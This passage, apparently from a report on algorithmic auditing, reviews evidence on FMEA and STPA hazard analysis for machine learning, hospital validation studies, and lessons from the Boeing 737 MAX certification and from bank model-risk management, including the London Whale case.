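Most of the direct evidence about AI comes from Shalaleh Rismani and various co-authors, several of them at Google. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* is based on interviews with 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the interviewee for about ten minutes.

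The participants liked the structure of STPA and FMEA. Their own methods varied from project to project, and although four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, these were sometimes optional for product teams. Many appreciated that STPA starts with the people who stand to lose something, and saw FMEA as a more orderly version of the brainstorming they already did.

They also saw where the methods would be hard to apply. FMEA needs a list of functions, but one researcher pointed out that a large model has no clear internal boundaries between them. Others asked how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Some asked whether the severity score should reflect the company's interests or those of the people affected. Scoring likelihood was also a concern, and one researcher said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A product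 manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a different kind of person.

These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and nobody had yet used the methods on a real product. Rismani and colleagues mention an earlier, more pessimistic study with eight participants, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They also accept that neither method can be used to decide whether a product should exist. An FMEA might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it would not resolve the objection to automating that judgement at all.

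The following year, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on a text-to-image model. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then applied each method to three stages of the product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
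|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47, but the match means little because the analysts did not try to make the lists complete. The lists differ in content. FMEA was good at finding ways a filter could go wrong. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might not recognise words that artists from those groups use.

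STPA also revealed this, along with problems between teams. The ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In another case, the product team adjusted the image model without seeing what the filter on the finished images was blocking. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

The study shows that someone with limited knowledge of a model can produce a long and plausible list of possible failures in a few days, but not how good the list is. One person led all six analyses, so anything learned from one method could have influenced the other. The team compared its findings with published research, which can confirm only problems that are already known. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened.

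### PHASE, a version of STPA for AI

*From Silos to Systems* turns this experience into a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. It keeps the four steps of STPA and changes what analysts look for in each. The changes come from three case studies: the text-to-image model, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and a Dutch hospital's model that warns of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection in newborn babies.

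In PHASE, losses include poor performance and social harms such as loss of privacy, as well as death and damage. Analysts draw the boundary of the analysis around a process, such as data collection or clinical use, because developers can control the data and the design but not exactly what a model learns.

PHASE also allows a component to change roles. The sepsis alarm only gives doctors information if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them. The same would happen with the ranking tool if a manager told recruiters to call the top twenty in order. The software would be unchanged, but the recruiters' judgement would no longer protect anyone from a bad score.

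The largest addition is a class of loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards, for example because of retraining, an update or a new use. Suppose the supplier of the ranking tool adds a feature that summarises each application, and recruiters start reading the summaries instead of the applications. An applicant can now be denied an interview because the summary leaves out a qualification, a risk that the audit of the scores never covered.

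The guideline includes a worked example about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge might misunderstand what the software needs and enter the wrong information. COMPAS returns a score anyway, without indicating the quality of the information, so the judge has no reason to suspect a mistake. An accuracy test that used correct records would miss this kind of error.

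Rismani and colleagues piloted PHASE with students on a graduate course and presented it at workshops, including one at Stanford. Four people also tried an early draft. The team say that the pilot helped to validate the guideline, but the results they report are feedback that they used to make the text clearer. Testing its validity would mean asking several groups to analyse the same system and comparing the hazards they found, or checking their lists against what later went wrong.

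The comparison between groups matters because the analyst's values affect the results. PHASE lets analysts include social factors but does not require them to. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds carry out the analysis and compare their lists.

### How well hospital teams predicted their own incidents

Hospitals have checked FMEA against real incidents. Their evidence concerns treatment by people and machines, so it applies to algorithmic systems only by analogy.

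In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams at two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards found that the teams had mapped the main steps correctly.

The trust's database held 22 relevant incident reports from the three years up to January 2009. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, in which the patient did not get the drug. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most commonly reported failure.

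The hospital teams may have missed this partly because of the form of the questions. A team that asks how each step could go wrong tends to picture someone doing the step badly. In STPA, the team first asks what happens if nobody does it. An FMEA can include the same question by listing complete loss of a function as a type of failure, as the FMEA for the text-to-image model did. No study has tested whether this question would have helped the hospital teams.

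The teams' scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen again at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also expected serious effects, whereas every reported incident had caused minor harm or none.

This does not prove that the teams were wrong, because twenty-two reports is a small sample and staff report only a fraction of what happens. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a hospital's reporting system caught about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patient records. The teams' estimates may therefore have been closer to the true frequency than the database was. But under-reporting cannot explain why the teams did not foresee the omitted doses, which staff did report.

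Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar pattern in their radiotherapy study. A physicist drew up 34 failure modes, and the seven members of the team scored them separately. For 17 of the 34, individual scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. If one person scores a failure 2 on one of these scales and another scores it 8, the second person's RPN is four times as high even if their other scores match. The team met for two hours and settled on a single score for each. Agreeing on scores makes the table tidier but adds no information about how often the failures happen.

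The hospital's records for two years contained 38 incidents connected with lung radiotherapy, and the FMEA had not predicted 13 of them. Those 13 included six delays, three problems with appointment times, and two occasions when staff did not take a required image. The team added four failure modes after reviewing the reports.

In each of the two hospital studies, the team had predicted the type of failure in roughly six or seven out of ten reported incidents. That is useful, and the radiotherapy analysis took only about 30 hours of staff time. The proportion partly depends on how finely a team divides its list, because a broad category matches more incidents but gives a tester less idea of where to look. Gilmore and Rowbottom grouped all the ways of producing an undeliverable treatment plan into one failure mode. Other published analyses of a single technique, radiosurgery, list from 86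 to 409 failure modes, and the longest took an estimated 258 hours.

### Asking language models for more failure modes

A language model might suggest possible failures that a team has overlooked. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already identified 290 possible failures in it.

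Physicists, engineers and software developers used four language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken these. Each person worked separately and wrote their own instructions, and some also gave the models the user manual. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were not in the earlier analyses.

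The experts scored only three of the 79 above the high-risk threshold, an RPN of 125. All three concerned responsibility. In one, a user skips a quality check, assuming that the software or a colleague has already done it. In another, each person leaves the decision to someone else without saying so. In the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines that the software draws around organs and tumours. These gaps between people resemble the gaps between teams that the text-to-image study found using STPA. Two groups of users in South Africa thought such risks plausible, but said that their own clinics had safeguards against them.

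The models were much less useful for scoring. Their average RPN for the 79 failures was 110, against 36 from the experts. They rated the failures as more severe (7.3 against 4.1) and harder to detect (5.4 against 2.8), but gave similar scores for occurrence. Part of the gap arose because, when two models proposed the same failure, the team kept the version with the higher number. The team didn't compare either set of scores with real incidents, so the experts' lower figures may also be wrong.

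It is also unclear how much the models contributed. The people using them knew the software well and guided them through many rounds of questions. Nair and colleagues did not ask a similar group to spend the same time looking for new failures without a model, so people might have found some of the same ones through another few hours of ordinary discussion.

### Using the list in an audit

Both methods are good at prompting questions and organising the answers. They connect each possible harm to something that a person can change. They also make a team write down how a whole system works, which one of the researchers interviewed in 2022 had found very difficult to get people to do. An auditor can use the methods in this way without trusting any of the scores. Shebl and colleagues even say that teams do not need to turn potential failures into numbers.

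The methods do not supply reliable probabilities. An occurrence score is a guess until somebody counts how often the failure happens, and multiplying it by two other guesses does not make it more reliable. If a company wants scores to help set priorities, it should keep each person's score as well as the agreed one, since a failure that one person rates 2 and another rates 8 is a good candidate for an early test. It should also look at the most severe failures separately, whatever their RPN.

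The hospital studies suggest that auditors should read incident reports before their first meeting. For the ranking tool, these would include complaints from applicants, corrections by recruiters and problems at other employers that use the same software. But the reports will cover few of the applicants whom the tool wrongly passed over, because those applicants seldom learn why they weren't called.

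For those failures, the auditors have to measure how often they happen. They could take 500 past applications that made the shortlist, add a career break to each, and run them through the tool again. If 90 drop out of the top twenty, the rate in that test is 18%, and the team can use that figure in the occurrence column instead of its guess.

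## What does aviation show about companies checking their own work?

Commercial flying is extremely safe, and aircraft manufacturers do much of the safety checking themselves, but the accident rate doesn't measure how much that checking contributed. Raji and colleagues, who cite a rate of one airline accident per two million flights, attribute it to many years of joint effort by manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators. Pilot training, engines and air traffic control all improved over the same period. Aviation is more useful to auditors for its working practices and for one thoroughly investigated case in which a manufacturer's checks on itself failed.

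### Practices that auditors can borrow

The simplest practice is the checklist. Raji and colleagues recommend basing checklists on failures that have happened and on hazards of the whole system. They also advise against yes/no questions, which people can tick without thinking. For the ranking tool, a checklist could replace "Has the team tested for bias?" with "How did the team check whether career breaks lower the score, and what did it find?", which requires an answer that an auditor can verify. Checklists carry over to machine learning with little change, although a list of past failures won't include new ones.

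Traceability means keeping a record that links every requirement to the reason for it, the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. If an aircraft computer must reject implausible sensor readings, for example, an auditor can trace that requirement back to the hazard that prompted it, and forward to the code that compares the readings and the test that fed in an implausible one. The auditor can also spot requirements that have no test and code that no requirement called for.

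In a learned model, the middle of that chain is missing. No engineer wrote a line telling the ranking tool to mark down career breaks, and the behaviour may depend on many numerical weights. Raji and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret, let alone relate to requirements, and that the origins of large datasets are often hard to trace. The employer can still link a requirement about career breaks to the training records, the people who chose them, the test results and whoever approved the launch. It can also trace the ordinary code around the model, such as the rule that shows only twenty names. But the auditor depends more on the test, because nobody can confirm that the model meets the requirement by reading it.

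Aviation also sets numerical limits on failure. For critical systems, the standard limit is one failure per billion hours of use. Even a risk that small adds up across a fleet. If a failure has probability p in each hour, the probability of at least one failure in n hours is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in any flight hour, the chance that it happens in a fleet flying 3 million hours a year is about 0.3% each year. Over a billion hours, the chance rises to about 63%.

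No manufacturer can test a system for billions of hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Independence is a poor assumption for learned models, since a second model trained on the same hiring records would probably also mark down applicants with career breaks. Companies can still adopt the practice of setting a limit before the test. For example, an employer might decide that adding a career break to shortlisted applications may push at most 2% of them out of the top twenty. Testing a few hundred past applications would be enough to show that a tool that pushes out 18% fails.

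Confidential incident reporting is the aviation practice that carries over most easily to algorithmic systems, because people can report a bad outcome without understanding the model. In Washington state, Boeing runs such a scheme with a union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in 2024, notes that confidential reporting without punishment has helped other companies, but that Boeing had the scheme at only some of its sites. Employees doubted the anonymity of Boeing's own system, Speak Up, and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports into the company's safety system. A manager with power over an employee's pay could also end up investigating that employee's report. A technology company that copied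 the reporting form could still have all these problems.

### Employees who act for the regulator

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve work on the regulator's behalf. These delegates inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs. The manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA introduced ODA in 2009, partly to ease its workload. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes delegation as common practice around the world.

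Regulators would struggle to do all the checking themselves. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while Boeing's delegated organisation had 1,500.

ODA is the closest parallel to a company auditing its own algorithms, but it is a stronger arrangement because a delegate's approval has the regulator's authority, and the regulator can supervise the delegates or take the work back.

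### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

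A manufacturer's safety assessment can include an FMEA, but the critical judgement in this case was how severe an unwanted MCAS activation would be. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing rated it "major", a less severe rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, be able to return the aircraft to level flight, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

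Boeing had pilots respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have triggered speed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake. The pilots therefore faced one clear problem instead of the several they would face at once in a real aircraft. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the pilot evaluation and kept its hazard rating.

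According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), Boeing's engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor because the safety analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic. They gave up the protection of a design that goes wrong only if two unlikely failures happen at once.

Boeing already had evidence against its assumptions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activations and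 faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA.

### What the FAA did not know

In 2013, according to the committee, a delegate agreed to a decision not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that emphasising it would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify the significant changes in a new version of an old aircraft. Because Boeing did not list MCAS among them, the FAA did not focus on it.

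The FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had extended MCAS in 2016. But The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know the software had become more powerful when he recommended leaving its oversight to Boeing. The formal risk assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers said such timing was not unusual. The agency certified the aircraft in March 2017.

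On 29 October 2018, one angle sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but a different crew switched off the electric controls that MCAS was using and landed safely. Their captain reported the warnings but not that the crew had switched off those controls, so the next crew lacked information that could have saved them. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. In both crashes, MCAS worked as designed but acted on a false reading. STPA is meant to anticipate this kind of accident.

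The FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. Gates describes the resulting draft report, which concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but found weaknesses in the process itself: FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models, the agency did not completely understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the ODA structure did not make delegates independent enough. The inspector general also documented pressure from Boeing managers to approve work "without sufficient time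 to perform a review". The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, but the inspector general's page on the report lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft.

An audit of an algorithm could fail in the same way. If the product team rates the ranking tool as low-risk, the auditors may choose a lighter review and never collect the evidence that would prove the rating wrong. They need to check the rating before using it to decide how closely to look, and again when the product changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS evolved.

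### Whether the protections improved

In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful to interfere with delegates' duties, including by putting undue pressure on them (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Boeing's surveys suggest that delegates have become less afraid. In 2019, 37.1% were concerned about retaliation if they reported interference. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that 24.1% of respondents were still concerned in a later survey, which Boeing commissioned from an outside firm.

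To find out why the fear of retaliation persisted, the FAA expert panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Boeing had reorganised the delegates' reporting lines, and the panel agreed that this reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But retaliation could still occur through salaries and the ranking of staff for furlough. A supervisor who influenced a delegate's pay also took part in the annual audit of that delegate's work, and some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice. The panel asked for data on whether the reforms were working, but Boeing had none. Because the panel relied mainly on interviews and documents, it could show how the protections might fail but not how often they did.

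The panel made 53 recommendations. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), 44 went to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all of them.

In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general published a separate audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing's factories, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). It covers 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. The audit also gives a figure of 15, which is the number of allegations the FAA had left unresolved for more than a year, not the number it upheld. These figures are evidence that the regulator was slow, but not of how many allegations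 were true.

The same audit found large gaps in the FAA's inspections, although inspectors completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, when the rules required 54. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors could choose what to examine, often relying on their own experience and whatever was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely looked at work outside the first weekday shift. The FAA's system recorded which process an inspector had examined only if the inspector found a fault, so the agency could not calculate how often processes failed. A company that records checks of its algorithms only when they find a fault will also be unable to calculate a failure rate.

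Boeing voluntarily disclosed its own breaches in about 63% of nearly 1,100 cases in those three years. It had a good reason to do so, because the FAA waives the fine if a breach was inadvertent and the company reports it promptly and fixes the cause. The percentage excludes breaches that nobody noticed or reported.

### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA stopped Boeing's delegates from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023 FAA officials began a request to return this authority, and the official who drafted it cited steady improvement in quality. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three in total between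 December 2020 and July 2023. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

In something close to an experiment, the FAA and Boeing then began issuing certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks in September 2025 (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that the two had produced comparable findings on production quality over the previous eight months (FAA, 2026). It returned full authority to Boeing three days later.

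Alternating weeks give a fairly good comparison, because both groups see aircraft from the same factories in the same period. But the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's delegates had a strong reason to be careful while the FAA was deciding whether to trust them. The comparison also covers only the last check on a finished aircraft, so it does not test whether delegates would challenge a flawed design, as they needed to do with MCAS.

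### Can delegation withstand commercial pressure?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", and the results from 2026 are consistent with that view. Returning the work to government employees might not remove commercial influence, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes FAA managers who sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

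There is also a good case that commercial pressure stops delegation from working. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2016, at the height of certification, 39% of the delegates who answered a Boeing survey perceived undue pressure. Complaints continued after Congress made it unlawful to interfere with delegates. In April 2024 the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), alleged that two delegates had received damaging performance reviews after they resisted pressure from Boeing. This is the union's side of a dispute.

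On balance, the evidence favours delegation with strong oversight over the view that pressure always defeats internal checks. A delegate raised the right concerns about MCAS in 2016, which would have been unlikely if that view were correct. But the necessary protections are hard to establish, and Boeing and the FAA had not fully done so five years after the crashes. Most companies that audit their own algorithms have no regulator in a comparable role, so their auditors have less support when a launch date is at stake.

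Independent review would not have been enough to stop MCAS, because a reviewer given the same incomplete safety assessment could have approved it in good faith. The committee accepts that Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the ten-second test result, but argues that manufacturers should have to disclose such evidence. Companies could apply the same rule to their own audits by requiring product teams to give auditors every test result that contradicts a risk rating, even when the auditors don't know to ask for it.

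## What does banking show about checking models independently?

Banking has the closest existing practice to algorithmic auditing. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate what a bond is worth and how much they could lose tomorrow, and regulators have long expected them to check those models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, shaped American practice for fifteen years. Regulators replaced it in April 2026 but kept most of its ideas.

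Model risk is the danger of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. For example, a bank would take on model risk if it built an accurate model from its loans to homeowners and then used it to assess students' loan applications.

### Following one model through the process

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. The model first goes into the inventory, a list of every model the bank uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose and inputs, any limits on its use, who built and validated it, and when the next validation is due. An inventory also helps auditors choose which systems to audit, a choice SMACTR leaves open, because they can't select a system they don't know exists.

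Next, the bank ranks the model by materiality, or how much depends on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides materiality into exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio, and purpose. A model that decides $2 billion of lending would rank high, while one that predicts customer visits to a branch might need only an entry in the inventory and an occasional check. The bank also has to look at its models together. If the credit-scoring model and the model that estimates future losses both rely on the same unemployment forecast, a bad forecast will make both less accurate.

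Validators normally check a model before its first use, starting with its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and data suit the job. They might find that all the loans in the training data date from years of low unemployment. They would also change the inputs slightly. If a 1% cut in an applicant's income raised the estimated chance of default from 4% to 9%, the model would be unstable.

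Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. After two years, the invented results for 10,000 loans might look like this:

| Band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 80 | 1.6% |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 135 | 4.5% |
| High risk | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 240 | 12% |
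| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 455 | 4.6% |

The model puts the bands in the right order but predicts far too few defaults. This may not matter much if the bank only uses the model to turn away the riskiest applicants, but if the bank also uses it to set interest rates, it will charge too little in every band. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap of 155 defaults. But a recession can make many of them default at once, so the validators have to work out whether the model was wrong or the two years were unusual.

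Two years is a long time to wait, so SR 11-7 also recommended early warnings. For this model, the bank could count borrowers who miss their first payment.

Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model. Overrides, in which a loan officer goes against the model, are one useful signal. If officers often approve applicants whom the model would reject, and those borrowers repay well, the model probably leaves out something that the officers can see. The bank can also compare its estimates with data from credit bureaus. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the bureau figures are also estimates.

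The process has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to copy it. Like the employer with the ranking tool, the bank sees outcomes only for people it accepted. Model risk management is also meant mainly to protect the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", where SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences more generally. A model that unfairly rejects a small group of applicants could cost the bank almost nothing and pass every step above. Fair-lending law would still apply, but the bank would need a separate test to find the problem.

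### Effective challenge

Validation is only useful if validators can find faults and get them fixed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC called this "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, someone who validates a loan model should not earn a bonus that grows with the number of loans, should understand both the statistics and the lending business, and should have the authority to restrict the model's use.

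SR 11-7 said that validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. But it treated independence as a means to an end, so developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks. A bank could show that its validators had influence by pointing to cases in which it had changed a model because of their work. Any company could check its own auditors' influence in the same way.

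The people who use a model can also challenge it, and they often know its quirks best. But they have less reason to question a result that favours them. A lending manager will complain much sooner about a model that rejects too many applicants than about one that accepts too many.

### What internal audit does

Validators usually belong to the second of the three lines. Internal auditors, in the third, check whether the validation is rigorous but don't repeat it. SR 11-7 barred auditors who had done validation work from assessing the overall model risk management framework. The IIA's *Auditing Model Risk Management* also makes the framework the subject of the audit.

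Suppose the validators reported the 455 defaults and told the bank to stop using the model to set interest rates. The internal auditors would check the pricing system's records to see whether it still uses the scores and, if so, find out who allowed it. They would not recalculate the default rates. They would also check whether the inventory is complete, whether validations happen on time, and whether the validators have the skill and standing to report bad news.

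This division of labour saves effort, but it works only if the auditors know enough about modelling to recognise a poor validation. Otherwise, they may check only that a report exists and has the right signatures.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. In 2012 the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the trader behind the positions the London Whale because they were so large. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the loss, summarised the evidence for regulators in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013).

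The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. One check on the traders was a limit on value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. At the 95% level, losses should exceed the estimate on about 5 days in 100. For four days in a row in January 2012, the office's VaR exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the entire bank.

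The office hurried through approval of a new VaR model instead of reducing its positions. Its staff expected the new model to cut VaR by 44%. The bank's Model Review Group approved it despite having unanswered questions about how the model worked and how the office would run it. The office's VaR fell by half on the first day. Over the first quarter of 2012, the face value of the portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to $157 billion. The new model showed none of the further breaches that the old one would have shown.

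In practice, someone had to type trading data into spreadsheets by hand, which introduced errors, and the formulas combining the spreadsheets needed repeated corrections. JPMorgan withdrew the model in May, and the office's VaR nearly doubled.

The staff had a respectable argument for replacing the old model. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new one, told investigators that the bank had not exceeded the old estimate on a single day in the previous year. If the old model had been accurate and each day independent of the last, the probability of that over 250 trading days would have been

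0.95^250 ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. The old model did look too cautious for a calm year. But a calm year reveals little about a bad one, and the Federal Reserve and OCC had warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. The office had also asked Hagan for a model that would produce lower numbers. This was the lopsided kind of challenge, and the Model Review Group was supposed to correct for it.

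The OCC later examined how the bank managed its VaR models and found that the review group could not do its job. JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that the group had rejected. It had used another for several years without a completed review because the developers never supplied the documents, and the group had not told senior management. The OCC attributed such cases to the group's "lack of stature" within the bank. The group was separate and had the right duties on paper, but it lacked the influence that SR 11-7 had called for.

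Another of the bank's models gave a better warning. It estimated how much the office could lose in a very bad year, of the kind expected only about once in a century. At the end of February this estimate rose to $6.3 billion, more than four times its level seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it showed that the risk was rising fast before the traders made their largest purchases. Levin's letter treats the figure as an accurate prediction because the eventual loss was almost the same. That overstates the model's accuracy, since it was estimating a rare loss and the traders bought a great deal more in March.

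### When a model decides how much capital its owner must hold

The Chief Investment Office had another reason to want lower numbers. A bank must fund part of its business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors are affected. Regulators set the minimum as a share of risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more:

required capital = minimum ratio × risk-weighted assets

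Since the 1990s, regulators have let some banks use their own models to calculate part of their risk-weighted assets. Because capital is expensive, a bank benefits from a lower estimate, which lets it hold less capital or lend more with the same capital, without reducing its risk.

In December 2011 the Chief Investment Office's head of trading proposed changes to three models that would cut the office's risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion. He expected changes to what the office owned to cut them by only $2 billion. A presentation in January put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under one the office was developing. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, for example, required capital would fall from about $3.2 billion to $1.7 billion. Hagan, who supplied the $20.9 billion figure, later told investigators that it was "not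 realistic".

One bank's emails can't show how common this is, but *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) examines it across German banks. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to set capital for loans. Those that did so switched one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old approaches in the same period. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, although the banks held less capital against them.

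The banks also charged higher interest on those loans. If they had honestly underestimated the risk, they would probably have charged too little as well. The higher rates suggest that the lending staff knew about risk that the regulatory models left out.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company. Each bank separately estimates the company's chance of default, so differences between the estimates can't come from the borrower. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower ones. Across a portfolio, the estimated probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point, which could raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for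 lasting differences between banks, such as some always being optimistic.

Both studies have much stronger designs than a single case history, and their findings agree with it. They cover banks whose capital models had to be validated, and validation evidently did not remove the bias. But neither study compares banks with strong and weak validators, so they don't show how much worse the estimates would have been without any checking.

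An employer could create the same incentive by letting the team behind its ranking tool choose the fairness measure that decides whether the tool may launch. The team could choose a measure that serves its own interests even if it calculates everything correctly. An auditor should ask which measures the team considered and whether it knew the results before it chose.

### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

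| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Non-compliance | Examiners cited the guidance when they criticised banks | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Independence | Details on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough to stay objective; rigour counts for more than structure |
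| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
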